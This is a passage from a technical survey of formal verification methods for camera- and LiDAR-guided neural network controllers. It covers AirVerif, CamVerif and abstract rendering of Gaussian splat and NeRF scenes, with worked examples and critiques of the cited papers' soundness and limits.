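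Sideways movement also uncovers surfaces in the middle of the picture. Suppose a door frame 1 m away hides part of a wall 10 m away. Moving the camera 0.1 m sideways shifts the door frame by 50 pixels and the wall by 5, which uncovers a strip 45 pixels wide showing 0.9 m of wall that was hidden in the first image. No warp of that image can produce the strip, so Durand and colleagues restrict their method to scenes with little parallax and no occlusion.

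Unlike a complete point cloud, a cloud from a single depth image does not contain the hidden wall. The pixel-wise method's version for single depth images assumes that every unseen point stays behind a seen one throughout the movement, to within a small tolerance in pixels. This assumption fails at the door frame, where even a 10 mm step opens a gap of 4.5 pixels.

Large translations cause a further problem, even for a perfectly flat runway. When an aircraft halves its distance to a marking, the warp spreads each old pixel over about four new ones, while the real camera records detail that was too fine for the first image. A long approach therefore needs many reference images. The runway test covered a range of 10 cm per image, and at that spacing a 1,000 m approach would take 10,000 images for forward movement alone. Durand and colleagues could certify only 16% of their images over that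 10 cm range.

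## Triangle-mesh scenes: constant-image regions and interval images

A triangle mesh describes every object by the triangles that make up its faces, including surfaces that a single image lacks. A renderer can therefore draw the wall behind a door frame once it comes into view. Habeeb and colleagues built two verifiers for vehicles that steer by camera through such scenes. AirVerif divides space into regions within which the camera records exactly the same image. CamVerif computes a range of colours for each pixel and can handle much larger scenes.

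### Dividing a floor plan by what a laser hits

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) presents an earlier method that divides space in a similar way for a robot with a LiDAR scanner. The robot moves on a flat map among obstacles with straight edges. The LiDAR sends out beams at fixed angles and measures how far each one travels before it hits something, and a ReLU network turns these distances into a command.

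Suppose a beam leaves the robot's position $q$ in direction $e$ and hits a wall whose points $z$ satisfy $n \cdot z = c$. The reading is

$$r = \frac{c - n\cdot q}{n \cdot e}$$

If the scanner never turns, $n \cdot e$ is constant, so the reading is an affine function of position. For a beam that meets the wall at 60 degrees from the perpendicular, each metre the robot moves towards the wall shortens the reading by 2 m.

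The formula changes where the beam passes a corner and hits a different obstacle edge. Sun and colleagues find these places by drawing a line from every corner, in the direction opposite to each beam, until it meets an obstacle. The lines and the obstacle edges cut the floor into cells, and within a cell each beam hits the same edge.

Within each cell, the scanner and the network then form one piecewise linear function of position, so a solver can determine exactly whether the robot can get from one cell to another in a single step. The solver has to consider the possible combinations of ReLUs being on or off. For one cell and a network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations could occur. For a network with 102 neurons, finding the impossible combinations in advance cut the time to check one transition from over an hour to 7 seconds.

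The number of cells grows quickly. A map with 8 corners and 8 beams has 111 cells, and one with 12 corners and 298 beams has 142,487. Computing the larger partition took 87 seconds, but finding the possible ReLU combinations took about two minutes per cell for a network with two layers of 40 neurons. At that rate, the larger partition would take about 200 days. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a safety verdict for a complete map.

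### Why different positions can share an image

A digital image can stay exactly the same when the camera moves because it has finitely many pixels, whereas a laser reading changes with almost every movement. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 100 pixels faces a post 10 m away. Moving the camera $s$ metres sideways shifts the edge of the post by $100s/10 = 10s$ pixels. The edge enters a new pixel column every 0.1 m, and the image stays the same in between. Doubling the resolution doubles the focal length to 200 pixels, so the image changes every 0.05 m.

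Habeeb and colleagues use these constant-image regions to treat the network as a black box, so the verifier needs no bounds on it. Every position in a region gives the network the same image, so running it once on that image determines the command for the whole region. The jumps that make binary images awkward for the runway network occur at the borders between regions.

The regions in this example are this large only because AirVerif moves each vertex (corner) of a triangle to the corner of the pixel that contains it. It then colours every pixel whose centre lies inside the adjusted triangle, so moving a vertex within a pixel does not change the image. A real pixel averages the light over its whole area. With 256 grey levels, it can register a black-and-white edge moving by 1/255 of a pixel, which would shrink the regions in the example from 0.1 m to 0.4 mm.

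Where triangles overlap, the pixel takes the colour of the nearest one. The renderer computes a triangle's depth at a pixel as a weighted average of the depths of its three vertices. Moving the camera 1 cm forward reduces every vertex's depth by 1 cm, and the weights stay the same as long as the vertices stay in their pixels. The same triangle therefore remains in front, and occlusion adds no further borders.

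This result depends on an inaccurate formula. In a perspective image, the reciprocal of depth, not depth itself, varies linearly across a flat surface. Take a long wall made of two large triangles, with its near end 5 m away and its far end 100 m away. Halfway between the ends in the image, the wall is 9.5 m away, but the formula's weighted average gives 52.5 m. If the program follows the printed formula, an object 20 m away at that point would show through the wall that should hide it. Dividing long surfaces into short triangles reduces the error.

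Triangles that extend beyond the picture cause another problem. The renderer cuts them off at the border, and the cut point slides along the triangle's edge as the camera moves. Its depth changes by a different amount from the depths of the triangle's vertices, and its colour can change too if the vertices have different colours. AirVerif requires only that the cut point stay in the same pixel, so two camera positions it places in one region can occasionally produce different images. Giving every triangle a single colour prevents the colour changes, but the depth order can still change where two surfaces nearly touch.

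### Flat borders for a camera that does not turn

AirVerif describes each region by linear inequalities. Let the camera be at $q$, facing along the $Z$ axis without rotation. A vertex $P$ lies in pixel column $k$ if

$$k \;\le\; u_0 + F\,\frac{P_x - q_x}{P_z - q_z} \;<\; k+1$$

The depth $P_z - q_z$ is positive for a vertex in front of the camera, so we can multiply through by it:

$$(k - u_0)(P_z - q_z) \;\le\; F(P_x - q_x) \;<\; (k + 1 - u_0)(P_z - q_z)$$

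Both inequalities are linear in the camera position. The division by depth, which the runway method had to move outside its network, disappears because the column borders are fixed numbers. Pixel rows give two more inequalities of the same form. The four inequalities together define a pyramid of camera positions with its tip at the vertex. A constant-image region is the intersection of the pyramids for all visible vertices, with similar constraints for the cut points and for vertices that must stay out of view.

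Standard renderers do not move vertices to pixel corners. Their images change when the line of sight through a pixel's centre crosses the edge of a triangle, and this border is flat too. Let $r$ be the direction of the line of sight and let the edge run from $A$ to $B$. The line of sight can meet the edge only if $q - A$, $r$ and $B - A$ lie in one plane, that is, if

$$(q - A)\cdot\big(r \times (B - A)\big) = 0$$

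When the orientation is fixed, $r$ is constant and the equation is linear in $q$, so it describes the plane that contains the edge and is parallel to the line of sight.

When the camera turns, $r$ turns with it, and the equation then contains products of the position and sines and cosines of the angle. Suppose the border is where the post appears in the centre of the image. A camera at distance $Z$ that has turned by an angle $\psi$ must then be $Z\tan\psi$ to the side of the post. This offset is 0 m for a camera 10 m away that has not turned, and 3.53 m for a camera 20 m away that has turned by 10 degrees. If the border were flat, the offset halfway between these cases, at 15 m and 5 degrees, would be 1.76 m, but it is actually 1.31 m. A finite set of linear inequalities can enclose such a curved border but cannot describe it exactly.

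Habeeb and colleagues therefore keep the camera facing the same way throughout. The command "turn left" makes their modelled drone move forward at 30 degrees to the left while still facing straight ahead. They suggest that real turns could be included if each command turned the vehicle by a fixed angle, whatever its position. All positions in a region would then still share an orientation, and the borders for that orientation would be flat. This would work only if the starting orientation were known exactly and nothing except the commands could turn the vehicle.

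### Following regions to the target

The drone has to pass a target plane without touching any triangle. AirVerif first uses Z3, a constraint solver, to find a position in the start region. It renders the image from that position and computes the constant-image region around it. It then uses Z3 to find a start position outside the regions computed so far, and repeats the process until no such position is left.

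For each region, AirVerif runs the network once and moves the region by the resulting command. The convex hull of the old and new regions, the smallest convex shape that contains both, covers all the flight paths between them. If a triangle intersects the hull, the drone can crash. Otherwise, AirVerif removes the part of the new region beyond the target plane, divides the rest into constant-image regions, and repeats these steps for each one.

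Every position in a region moves by the same amount, so this search adds no over-approximation. It always ends because Habeeb and colleagues assume that each command moves the drone forward by at least a fixed distance. The method is therefore sound and complete for the renderer and motion it models, subject to the exception for cut-off triangles. This argument does not cover drones that can hover or fly backwards.

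The amount of computation depends on the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The drone's images have 49 by 49 pixels, with a focal length of 68 pixels horizontally and 92 vertically. A vertex 10 m away therefore changes column about every 15 cm the camera moves sideways and changes row about every 11 cm it moves up or down. If the start region is a 1 cm cube and the scene has 100 vertices scattered at that distance, about 7 of them change column somewhere in the cube and about 9 change row, which cuts the cube into roughly 80 regions. With 1,000 vertices, the cube would have about 6,400 regions. A 640 by 480 image with the same field of view would give about 8,200 regions for just 100 vertices.

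To reduce the work, a second version of the search groups regions that receive the same command and moves the convex hull of the group as a unit. In the example with the post, suppose the drone can start anywhere along a 0.3 m line made up of three regions, each 0.1 m wide, and the network commands "straight" in the two outer regions and "left" in the middle one. The hull of the outer regions also covers the middle one, so the search includes flights that go straight from there. If a thin pole stands ahead of the middle region, the hull hits it. AirVerif traces the colliding part of the hull back, step by step, and checks whether any actual region in each group leads to it. Here none does, so it dismisses the collision and continues.

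### Finding crashes first

AirVerif also includes a falsifier, which collects as many different crashes as possible so that engineers can retrain the network on them. It uses the same regions but explores the most dangerous ones first. The potential at a point in the scene is the sum of $1/d$ over the nearby obstacles, where $d$ is the distance to each obstacle. The gradient of this potential points towards the obstacles. A region's priority is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at one point in the region and the network's command at that point.

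If the gradient points 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, a region where the network commands "right" has priority 1. Regions where it commands "straight" or "left" have priorities of 0.87 and 0.5, respectively. The falsifier follows the highest-priority region first and continues searching after every crash it finds.

Habeeb and colleagues compared the falsifier with ordinary simulations that started from random points and used the same priorities. In seven scenes where crashes were rare, the simulations found none in 30 minutes. The falsifier found between 1 and 12 crashes per scene and took between 27 seconds and 12 minutes to find the first. A random starting point is unlikely to lie in a tiny colliding region, but the falsifier tests the region as a whole. In two scenes with frequent crashes, the simulations did better, finding 23 and 15 crashes to the falsifier's 8 and 3, and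 they needed only a second to find the first.

### AirVerif on a road-following drone

The controller in these experiments came from a real quadcopter that had flown along several roads. Its network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and selects left, straight or right. The modelled scenes contained a road with tree-like obstacles and were made of 16 to 286 triangles. The start region was usually a 1 cm cube, and the target plane was 9.5 m ahead. Habeeb and colleagues treated the drone as a point but say the method extends to polyhedral vehicles.

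AirVerif was tested on 18 combinations of scene and start region. Without grouping, it settled nine of them within a 30-minute limit, proving two safe and finding a crash in the other seven. With grouping and no time limit, it settled all 18, taking between half a minute and 45 minutes for each. In one unsafe case, however, the grouped search took 45 minutes to find a crash that the ungrouped search had found in 69 seconds, because the ungrouped search follows one region to the end before computing the next.

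In the largest scene, Z3 could not list all the images visible from one 1 cm start cube within three minutes per request, so Habeeb and colleagues reduced the start region to a quarter of its volume. AirVerif proved this smaller region safe in 16 minutes.

### Giving each pixel a range of colours

An interval image gives lower and upper bounds on each pixel's red, green and blue values across all views from a region, so the individual images don't have to be listed. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) compute these bounds in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*.

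The computation handles one triangle at a time. A single triangle has only three vertices, so a small region contains few different images of it, and the method for constant-image regions finds them quickly. For each image, CamVerif records the triangle's colour and range of possible depths at every pixel the triangle covers. The other pixels get the background colour and infinite depth. CamVerif then combines the images by taking the lowest and highest colour values and depths at each pixel.

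The method then merges the triangles at each pixel. It finds the smallest of their maximum depths and discards any triangle whose minimum depth exceeds that value, because that triangle is behind another surface in every view. It then joins the colour ranges of the remaining triangles.

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle about 10 m away, a green one about 20 m away and a white background. The red triangle has four images, and in two of them it covers a pixel near the edges of both triangles. The green triangle has two images and covers that pixel in one of them.

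| | Red value | Green value | Blue value | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle or background | 255 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | 10 m to infinity |
| Green triangle or background | 0 to 255 | 255 | 0 to 255 | 20 m to infinity |
| Merged pixel | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | |

Each triangle misses the pixel in some view, so both maximum depths are infinite and neither triangle can be ruled out. The pixel can only be red, green or white, but the merged ranges allow all 16.8 million colours. The red triangle covers the pixel two columns away in every view, at a depth of 10 to 10.5 m. The green triangle is at least 20 m away, so it is ruled out there and that pixel is pure red.

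The merge can also add colours that no view contains. Suppose the green triangle covered the first pixel in every view. The pixel would then always be red or green, so its blue value should be 0. But the red triangle's range includes the white background from the views where it misses the pixel, so the merged blue value still runs from 0 to 255. Treating the background as a separate surface at infinite depth would avoid this.

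The renderer blends the colours of a triangle's three vertices, but the interval computation in the printed algorithm uses only the colour of the first. The ranges are therefore guaranteed to contain the rendered colour only if each triangle has a single colour. Blending the vertex colours at the pixel's centre, as the renderer does, would remove this restriction.

Like a robustness query, an interval image lets each pixel vary independently, but its ranges are wide only where moving the camera can change the picture much. Most pixels in the middle of a large, evenly coloured surface stay fixed.

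### Splitting regions when the answer is unclear

An interval image represents many different inputs, so CamVerif uses α,β-CROWN to check, for each of the three commands, whether any image within the ranges could make the network output it. It then moves the whole region once for each command that remains possible. These moves form a tree that branches wherever the network could give more than one command. If every branch reaches the target without hitting a triangle, the system is safe.

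When a branch hits a triangle, the collision may be spurious, because the region may include positions where the network would never give the command that leads there. CamVerif traces the colliding part back to the last fork and computes a new interval image for that smaller region. There are then three possibilities:

- The network cannot give the colliding command anywhere in the smaller region. The collision is spurious.
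- It can give only that command. The whole smaller region leads to the crash, and CamVerif checks in the same way whether the drone can get there from the previous fork.
- It might give that command or another. CamVerif cuts the smaller region into a grid of cubes and repeats the test on each.

If some cubes are still undecided after a set number of rounds, CamVerif divides them into constant-image regions, which give exact answers. So in principle it can settle every query that AirVerif can, but it computes exact regions only where the interval images are too coarse.

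### What the second method gained

Habeeb and colleagues ran both tools on 33 queries. AirVerif settled 15 and hung on the rest, usually because a request to the solver never returned. CamVerif settled 28. The table shows a selection of the queries. Neither tool settled the last one, and the others are all safe. The final column shows how many commands CamVerif could rule out across all steps of the search.

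| Scene | Edges in mesh | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif | Commands ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest road | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min | 24 of 36 |
| Road with obstacles | 636 | 10.5 m | 28 min | 4.8 h | 121 of 435 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | hung | 48 min | 23 of 36 |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | hung | 64 min | 18 of 27 |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | hung | 36 h | 81 of 654 |
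| London streets | 95,850 | 10.5 m | hung | 76 h | 5 of 1,191 |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 25.5 m | hung | undecided after 20 h | 61 of 420 |

Habeeb and colleagues generated the London scenes from OpenStreetMap data. The London mesh has roughly 32,000 to 64,000 triangles, depending on how many share edges, at least 100 times as many as AirVerif's largest scene. The warehouses belong to a second case study, in which a robot follows a yellow line on the floor using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The drone's images are still 49 by 49 pixels, and the robot's camera is similar.

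In the buildings scene, CamVerif gains by covering the 1 cm start cube with one interval image instead of enumerating its constant-image regions. AirVerif spent more than nine hours on the cube and found only 22 of those regions. CamVerif computed the interval image in three minutes and needed no finer division for the rest of the proof.

On small scenes, the exact method, AirVerif, is usually better. It was faster than CamVerif on 12 of the 15 queries that both tools settled. In a scene with 39 edges, AirVerif took 126 seconds, while CamVerif took over three hours because it had to split regions into 240 pieces to rule out three spurious collisions.

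The London result is less impressive than the size of the mesh suggests. In a second London scene, with 68,400 edges, CamVerif did not rule out any command at any of 403 steps, so its proof covers a drone that picks left, straight or right arbitrarily each time. Such a drone can drift at most about 6 m to either side over 10.5 m, and evidently no building or tree stands in the area it can reach. The proof took 82 hours but establishes nothing about the network, since checking the map alone would have given the same answer. In the scene with 95,850 edges, the network's behaviour could have mattered at no more than five places.

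The proof for the simplest scene is much more informative about the controller, because CamVerif ruled out two of the three commands at every step. That left a single path of 12 steps over 10.5 m, so the modelled drone flies almost 0.9 m between images. The real drone takes an image about every 33 ms and would have to fly at about 95 km/h to cover that distance between images. At 1 m/s, the speed in the printed control matrix, it would take more than 300 images on the way to the target. Neither tool has handled a search that deep, and all five queries over 25.5 m remained undecided after 20 hours.

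The start regions are also tiny compared with the uncertainty in a real drone's position. Most are 1 cm cubes, and the largest is a 3 cm cube, for which CamVerif found a crash in about an hour. Covering a starting area 1 m wide and 1 m high would require 10,000 of the 1 cm cubes. At 48 minutes per cube, as in the buildings scene, checking them all would take one computer 11 months.

### Later work

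The doctoral thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Habeeb, 2025) presents both methods and adds a way to reuse proofs after retraining. A retrained network may give different commands, which would normally require a new proof. Habeeb checks whether two networks' outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount on the same inputs, and uses a related measure to compare how the vehicles they control behave. The experiments for this part use a rocket landing system.

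The main gap Habeeb and colleagues left for interval images was rotation. Curved borders are less of an obstacle for interval images than for exact regions, because an interval image only has to enclose every view. Ladner and colleagues enclose rotated views of flat markings, and mention constant-image regions as another way to verify controllers. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute ranges of pixel colours for Gaussian splat scenes while the camera moves and turns. They point out that their bounds could in principle cover the mesh renderer too, because that renderer uses the same basic operations.

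Both tools assume a static scene and constant lighting, so Mitra and colleagues list AirVerif's environment as deterministic. A proof for one mesh and one camera does not carry over to another scene, and building an accurate mesh of a real place takes a lot of work. Gaussian splat scenes and neural radiance fields reduce that work because software can reconstruct them from photographs.

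## Bounding every rendering of a Gaussian splat scene or neural radiance field

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) describes how to build a Gaussian splat scene from photographs of a static scene. Software works out the camera's pose for each photograph and the positions of some points in the scene. The method puts a Gaussian at each point, then uses gradient descent to adjust the Gaussians, while also adding and removing some, until renderings from those poses match the photographs. The resulting scenes contain 1 to 5 million Gaussians. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in the weights of neural networks instead.

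Abstract rendering, a method by Li and colleagues, takes a range of camera poses and returns an abstract image, which gives lower and upper bounds on each pixel's colour that hold for every rendering from that range. Their first version, from March 2025, handled Gaussian splat scenes, and the version they presented at NeurIPS later that year added neural radiance fields (NeRFs).

### Rendering a splat scene

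Each Gaussian $i$ has a centre $\mu_i$, a 3 by 3 covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ that gives its size, shape and direction, an opacity $o_i$ between 0 and 1, and a colour $c_i$. The renderer first moves it into the camera's frame:

$$(X_i, Y_i, Z_i) = R\,(\mu_i - q),\qquad \Sigma_i^{\text{cam}} = R\,\Sigma_i R^\top$$

The NeurIPS paper's listing shortens the second formula to $R\,\Sigma_i$, which is wrong for a covariance matrix. The error probably comes from the March version, where Li and colleagues store a factor $M_i$ with $\Sigma_i = M_iM_i^\top$. Multiplying that factor by $R$ alone is correct.

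The pinhole formula then gives the image position of the centre. A perspective view of a 3D Gaussian is not exactly a 2D Gaussian, as Ye and Kanazawa (2023), in *Mathematical Supplement for the gsplat Library*, point out, so renderers replace the formula with its derivative at the centre:

$$J_i = \begin{pmatrix} F/Z_i & 0 & -F X_i/Z_i^2 \\ 0 & -F/Z_i & F Y_i/Z_i^2 \end{pmatrix},\qquad S_i = J_i\,\Sigma_i^{\text{cam}} J_i^\top$$

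The 2 by 2 matrix $S_i$ describes the splat, an elliptical blot in the image. The approximation is poor near the edge of a wide picture, where *AAA-Gaussians* (2025) reports that it stretches Gaussians and produces cloud-like artefacts. A proof about this renderer covers images with those artefacts.

Next, the renderer computes how strongly the splat covers a given pixel. If $\Delta_i$ is the offset from the splat's centre to the pixel's centre, the effective opacity is

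$$\alpha_i = o_i\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\,\Delta_i^\top S_i^{-1}\Delta_i\big)$$

For example, a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, 20 m in front of a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels, has a standard deviation of 2 pixels in the image. If its opacity is 0.8, its effective opacity is 0.8 at the centre and 0.49 two pixels away.

Finally, the renderer sorts the Gaussians by the depth $Z_i$ of their centres and blends them from front to back:

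$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j\,:\,Z_j < Z_i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

If a red splat with an effective opacity of 0.8 lies in front of a green one with 0.5, the pixel receives 0.8 of red and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of green. If the green splat is in front, the pixel receives 0.5 of green and 0.4 of red.

Standard renderers take two shortcuts that this algorithm leaves out. They skip any splat that contributes less than 1/255 at a pixel (Radl, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *StopThePop*), and they stop blending once the pixel is almost opaque. One skipped splat makes no visible difference, but 100 of them with an effective opacity of 0.003 each would together cover 26% of the pixel. Li and colleagues also simplify colour by giving each Gaussian one fixed colour, whereas in the scenes of Kerbl and colleagues the colour depends on the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections.

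### Rendering a neural radiance field

A NeRF has no list of objects to project, so the renderer works along each pixel's line of sight. Let $e$ be the unit vector in that direction, which depends on the pixel and on the camera's rotation. The renderer divides the first $L$ metres of the line into $N$ equal pieces and takes the midpoint of each:

$$x_i = q + \big(i - \tfrac12\big)\frac{L}{N}\,e$$

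One network returns the density $\sigma_i$ of the scene at $x_i$, and another returns the colour $c_i$ seen there from direction $e$. The density determines how much light the piece blocks:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \exp(-\sigma_i L/N)$$

With $L$ = 10 m and 100 samples, each piece is 10 cm long, and a piece with a density of 7 per metre blocks half the light. The renderer then blends the samples with the same formula it would use for splats. Kerbl and colleagues stress that the two methods share this formula, although their algorithms compute it very differently.

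Li and colleagues chose the fixed midpoints. The original *NeRF* (2020) draws one random position from each piece, because fixed positions would limit the detail that the network can represent. Random samples are inconvenient for a verifier, which needs the same pose always to give the same image. But with fixed samples, a pole 5 cm thick may lie between two samples and be absent from the image, then appear when the camera moves 5 cm forward. The proof covers a camera that sees the pole appear and disappear in this way.

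### Passing a range of poses through the renderer

Abstract rendering treats the renderer as one long calculation and bounds each intermediate quantity above and below by linear functions of the pose. CROWN computes most of these bounds, as it does for the layers of a network. Linear bounds can also enclose division by depth, which required a calculation separate from the runway network. The function $1/Z$ curves upwards, so a tangent lies below it and a chord (the straight line between its end points) lies above it. For a Gaussian 1 m to the side and between 10 and 12.5 m away, the true image position $400/Z$ runs from 40 pixels to 32. The tangent at 10 m gives 30 pixels at the far end, which is 2 pixels too low. The chord is correct at both ends and 0.4 pixels too high in the middle.

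These bounds require depth to stay positive. If the camera might move past a Gaussian somewhere in the range of poses, that Gaussian needs separate treatment. Standard renderers discard Gaussians very close to the camera.

The earlier splat shows how the pieces combine. Suppose the camera moves sideways by $s$, between 0 and 0.1 m, towards a position where the splat's centre lies exactly on the pixel. The offset shrinks from 2 pixels to 0, so $\Delta = 2 - 20s$, and the effective opacity is $0.8\exp(-\Delta^2/8)$. Over this range, $\Delta^2$ lies between $2\Delta - 1$ and $2\Delta$. A tangent and a chord enclose the exponential in the same way as the reciprocal. Substituting each bound into the next gives

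$$0.4 + 4s \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 0.56 + 3.15s$$

to two decimal places. At $s$ = 0.05 m, the bounds are 0.60 and 0.72, while the true value is 0.71. Both bounds rise with $s$, so they preserve the fact that the splat covers more of the pixel as the camera approaches that position.

The scene can vary as well as the pose. Li and colleagues let two roadside trees move by up to 1 m in one demonstration and vary the trees' colour or opacity in others. Linear constraints can require all the Gaussians in a tree to shift by the same amount. If each Gaussian could shift independently, the abstract image would also have to cover trees whose Gaussians had moved apart.

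Three operations need more than tangents and chords: inverting $S_i$, sorting by depth, and adding up the long products in the blending formula.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the textbook formula for the inverse is

$$\frac{1}{ad - bc}\begin{pmatrix} d & -b \\ -c & a\end{pmatrix}$$

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on the inverse of a 2×2 matrix because the same entries appear in the numerator and denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, $a$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, $d$ between 0.9 and 1.3, and $b$ and $c$ between −0.02 and 0.02. The first entry of the inverse, $d/(ad-bc)$, is then almost exactly $1/a$, so it ranges from 1.11 to 1.67. Interval arithmetic gives 0.77 to 2.41 because it treats the two occurrences of $d$ as independent. For the upper bound, it uses 1.3 in the numerator and 0.9 in the denominator.

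Li and colleagues expand the inverse around a fixed reference matrix $X_0$, usually the centre of the range. For an uncertain matrix $X$, let $D = -(X - X_0)X_0^{-1}$, the relative deviation from the reference. Then $X = (I - D)X_0$, and

$$X^{-1} = X_0^{-1}\,(I + D + D^2 + \dots + D^k) + E_k,\qquad \|E_k\| \le \|X_0^{-1}\|\,\frac{\|D\|^{k+1}}{1-\|D\|}$$

The only uncertain matrix in the sum is $D$, which is linear in $X$, and computing the sum takes only multiplication and addition. The method subtracts the limit on $\|E_k\|$ from every entry for the lower bound and adds it for the upper bound.

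As a scalar example, let $X$ lie between 3 and 5 and take $X_0 = 4$, so $D = 1 - X/4$ lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Stopping at $k = 1$ gives $\frac14(1 + D)$, with an error of at most 0.021. At $X = 3$, the approximation is 0.3125 and the true value of $1/X$ is 0.3333, so the error reaches this bound. At $k = 8$, the default in the March version, the maximum error is about one millionth.

For the matrix example, Li and colleagues measure the width of the result by squaring the ranges of the four entries, adding them up and taking the square root. They report 1.22 for the textbook formula and 0.70 for the series, while sampling gives 0.66. At order 8, the error term would be smaller than 0.00002, so the remaining gap between 0.70 and 0.66 must come from bounding the powers of $D$. The printed example gives −0.2 as the lower limit of $b$. This must be a misprint for −0.02, since with −0.2 the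 true width would be 0.79 and a bound of 0.70 would be unsound.

The series converges only if $\|D\| < 1$ for every matrix in the range. If the condition fails, the March version splits the range and tries again. Long, thin splats are most likely to break the condition, because $ad$ and $bc$ nearly cancel. In one example from Li and colleagues, no entry of the covariance matrix varied by more than about 1.2%, yet the first entry of its inverse ranged from 38 to 52. For that splat, $\|D\|$ reaches about 0.2, so ranges five times as wide would break the condition. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians, which made the bounds visibly tighter and gives engineers who want a proof a reason to reconstruct scenes this way.

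### Replacing the sort with pairwise comparisons

Sorting loosens the bounds in a different way. In a second example from Li and colleagues, two white Gaussians have effective opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 and depths of $x$ and $x + 1$, where $x$ ranges from −1 to 1. Only the difference in depth matters, so we can measure both depths from a point well in front of the camera. The first Gaussian is always nearer, and the pixel's brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

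Bounding each depth separately hides this. The first depth lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2, so either Gaussian could apparently be in front. The front and back positions in the sorted list then each have an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8. Treating these as independent gives a brightness between 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The upper value counts the more opaque Gaussian twice and is brighter than white.

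Li and colleagues remove the sorted list. They write the blending formula with an indicator that compares two depths directly:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j}\big(1 - \alpha_j\,\mathbb 1[Z_i > Z_j]\big)$$

The indicator is 1 if Gaussian $j$ is in front of Gaussian $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the product includes exactly the Gaussians that hide $i$. In the example, the difference between the depths is $x - (x+1) = -1$ for every $x$, so both indicators are certain and the result is exactly 0.9. In a scene with a red, a green and a blue Gaussian, where each coordinate could vary by 0.3, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575. The highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

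The method takes a lot of computation because a pixel covered by $N$ splats needs $N^2$ comparisons. For one 48 by 48 image, the program of Li and colleagues processed an average of about 5,250 Gaussians for each tile of 8 by 8 pixels, or about 28 million comparisons per pixel. The scene has 113,368 Gaussians, so the program must discard most of them before this stage. That is sound only if each discarded Gaussian is negligible from every pose in the range and the bounds allow for the possible combined effect of all the discarded ones. Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining looseness to the repeated multiplications in the products, which contain thousands of uncertain factors.

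### When the depth order changes

The example with two white Gaussians behaves like a camera that moves without turning. If $f$ is the direction in which the camera faces, the depth of a Gaussian is $f\cdot(\mu_i - q)$, and the difference between two depths is

$$Z_i - Z_j = f\cdot(\mu_i - \mu_j)$$

The camera's position $q$ cancels, so the splats stay in the same order wherever the camera moves, as long as it keeps facing the same way. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis doesn't change the order either, because $f$ stays the same.

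Turning to the side can swap the depth order of two overlapping splats. If their centres are 0.5 m apart sideways and 1 cm apart in depth, a turn of 1.1 degrees can be enough. The pixel's colour then jumps, which for the red and green splats from before means going from 0.8 red and 0.1 green to 0.4 red and 0.5 green. Radl and colleagues call this effect "popping" and treat it as a visual defect. It also matters for verification, because a splat renderer has no finite Lipschitz constant over a range of turns in which such a swap occurs, for the same reason as the binary runway images.

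If a swap lies inside the range of poses, the indicator can be 0 or 1, and the pairwise formula loses its advantage. For the two white Gaussians, it becomes

$$C = 0.8 + 0.5 - 0.4\,\big(\mathbb 1[Z_1 > Z_2] + \mathbb 1[Z_2 > Z_1]\big)$$

Bounding the two indicators separately allows both to be 0, which gives 1.3, or both to be 1, which gives 0.5. This range is wider than the 0.6 to 1.2 that came from sorting. One of the two Gaussians must be in front, so requiring the indicators to add up to 1 would restore the exact value of 0.9, but the published algorithm has no such constraint. Clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1 is always sound, because blending never produces a colour outside it.

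Equal depths cause a related problem. Li and colleagues state that the pairwise formula agrees with sorting for all inputs, but when two depths are equal, neither indicator is 1, so neither Gaussian hides the other. The two white Gaussians then give 1.3, while a sorting renderer puts one of them first and gives 0.9. This is harmless if the range includes poses on both sides of the tie, because the bounds then cover both orders. The bounds would be unsound if two Gaussians had the same depth throughout the range, as two marks on a wall do when the camera faces the wall squarely and moves without rotating. Breaking ties by the Gaussians' index numbers would fix the formula.

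Few pairs of splats have an undecided depth order when the range of poses is small. Suppose 1,000 splats cover a pixel, with depths spread evenly at random over 10 m and centres typically 0.1 m apart sideways. Turning the camera by 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) changes the difference between two depths by typically 0.1 mm, so on average about 5 of the 500,000 pairs swap order.

A different renderer could reduce the problem. Radl and colleagues sort the Gaussians separately for each pixel, by the depth at which each contributes most along the line of sight. For a given line of sight, this order depends on the camera's position but not on where it is facing. Swaps still occur, because moving the camera can change the order and turning it gives each pixel a new line of sight. *AbacusGS* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that blend with order-independent formulas such as weighted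 sums, which avoid these jumps but require retraining or fine-tuning the scene. Its own renderer keeps the usual formula and sorts boxes of splats, averaging 31 splats each, which would leave almost a thousand times fewer pairs to compare. The stored order within a box reverses when the camera crosses a certain plane, so camera movement would cause new jumps. This renderer was designed for speed, and Li and colleagues bound only the standard renderer.

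### Adding up the blending products from back to front

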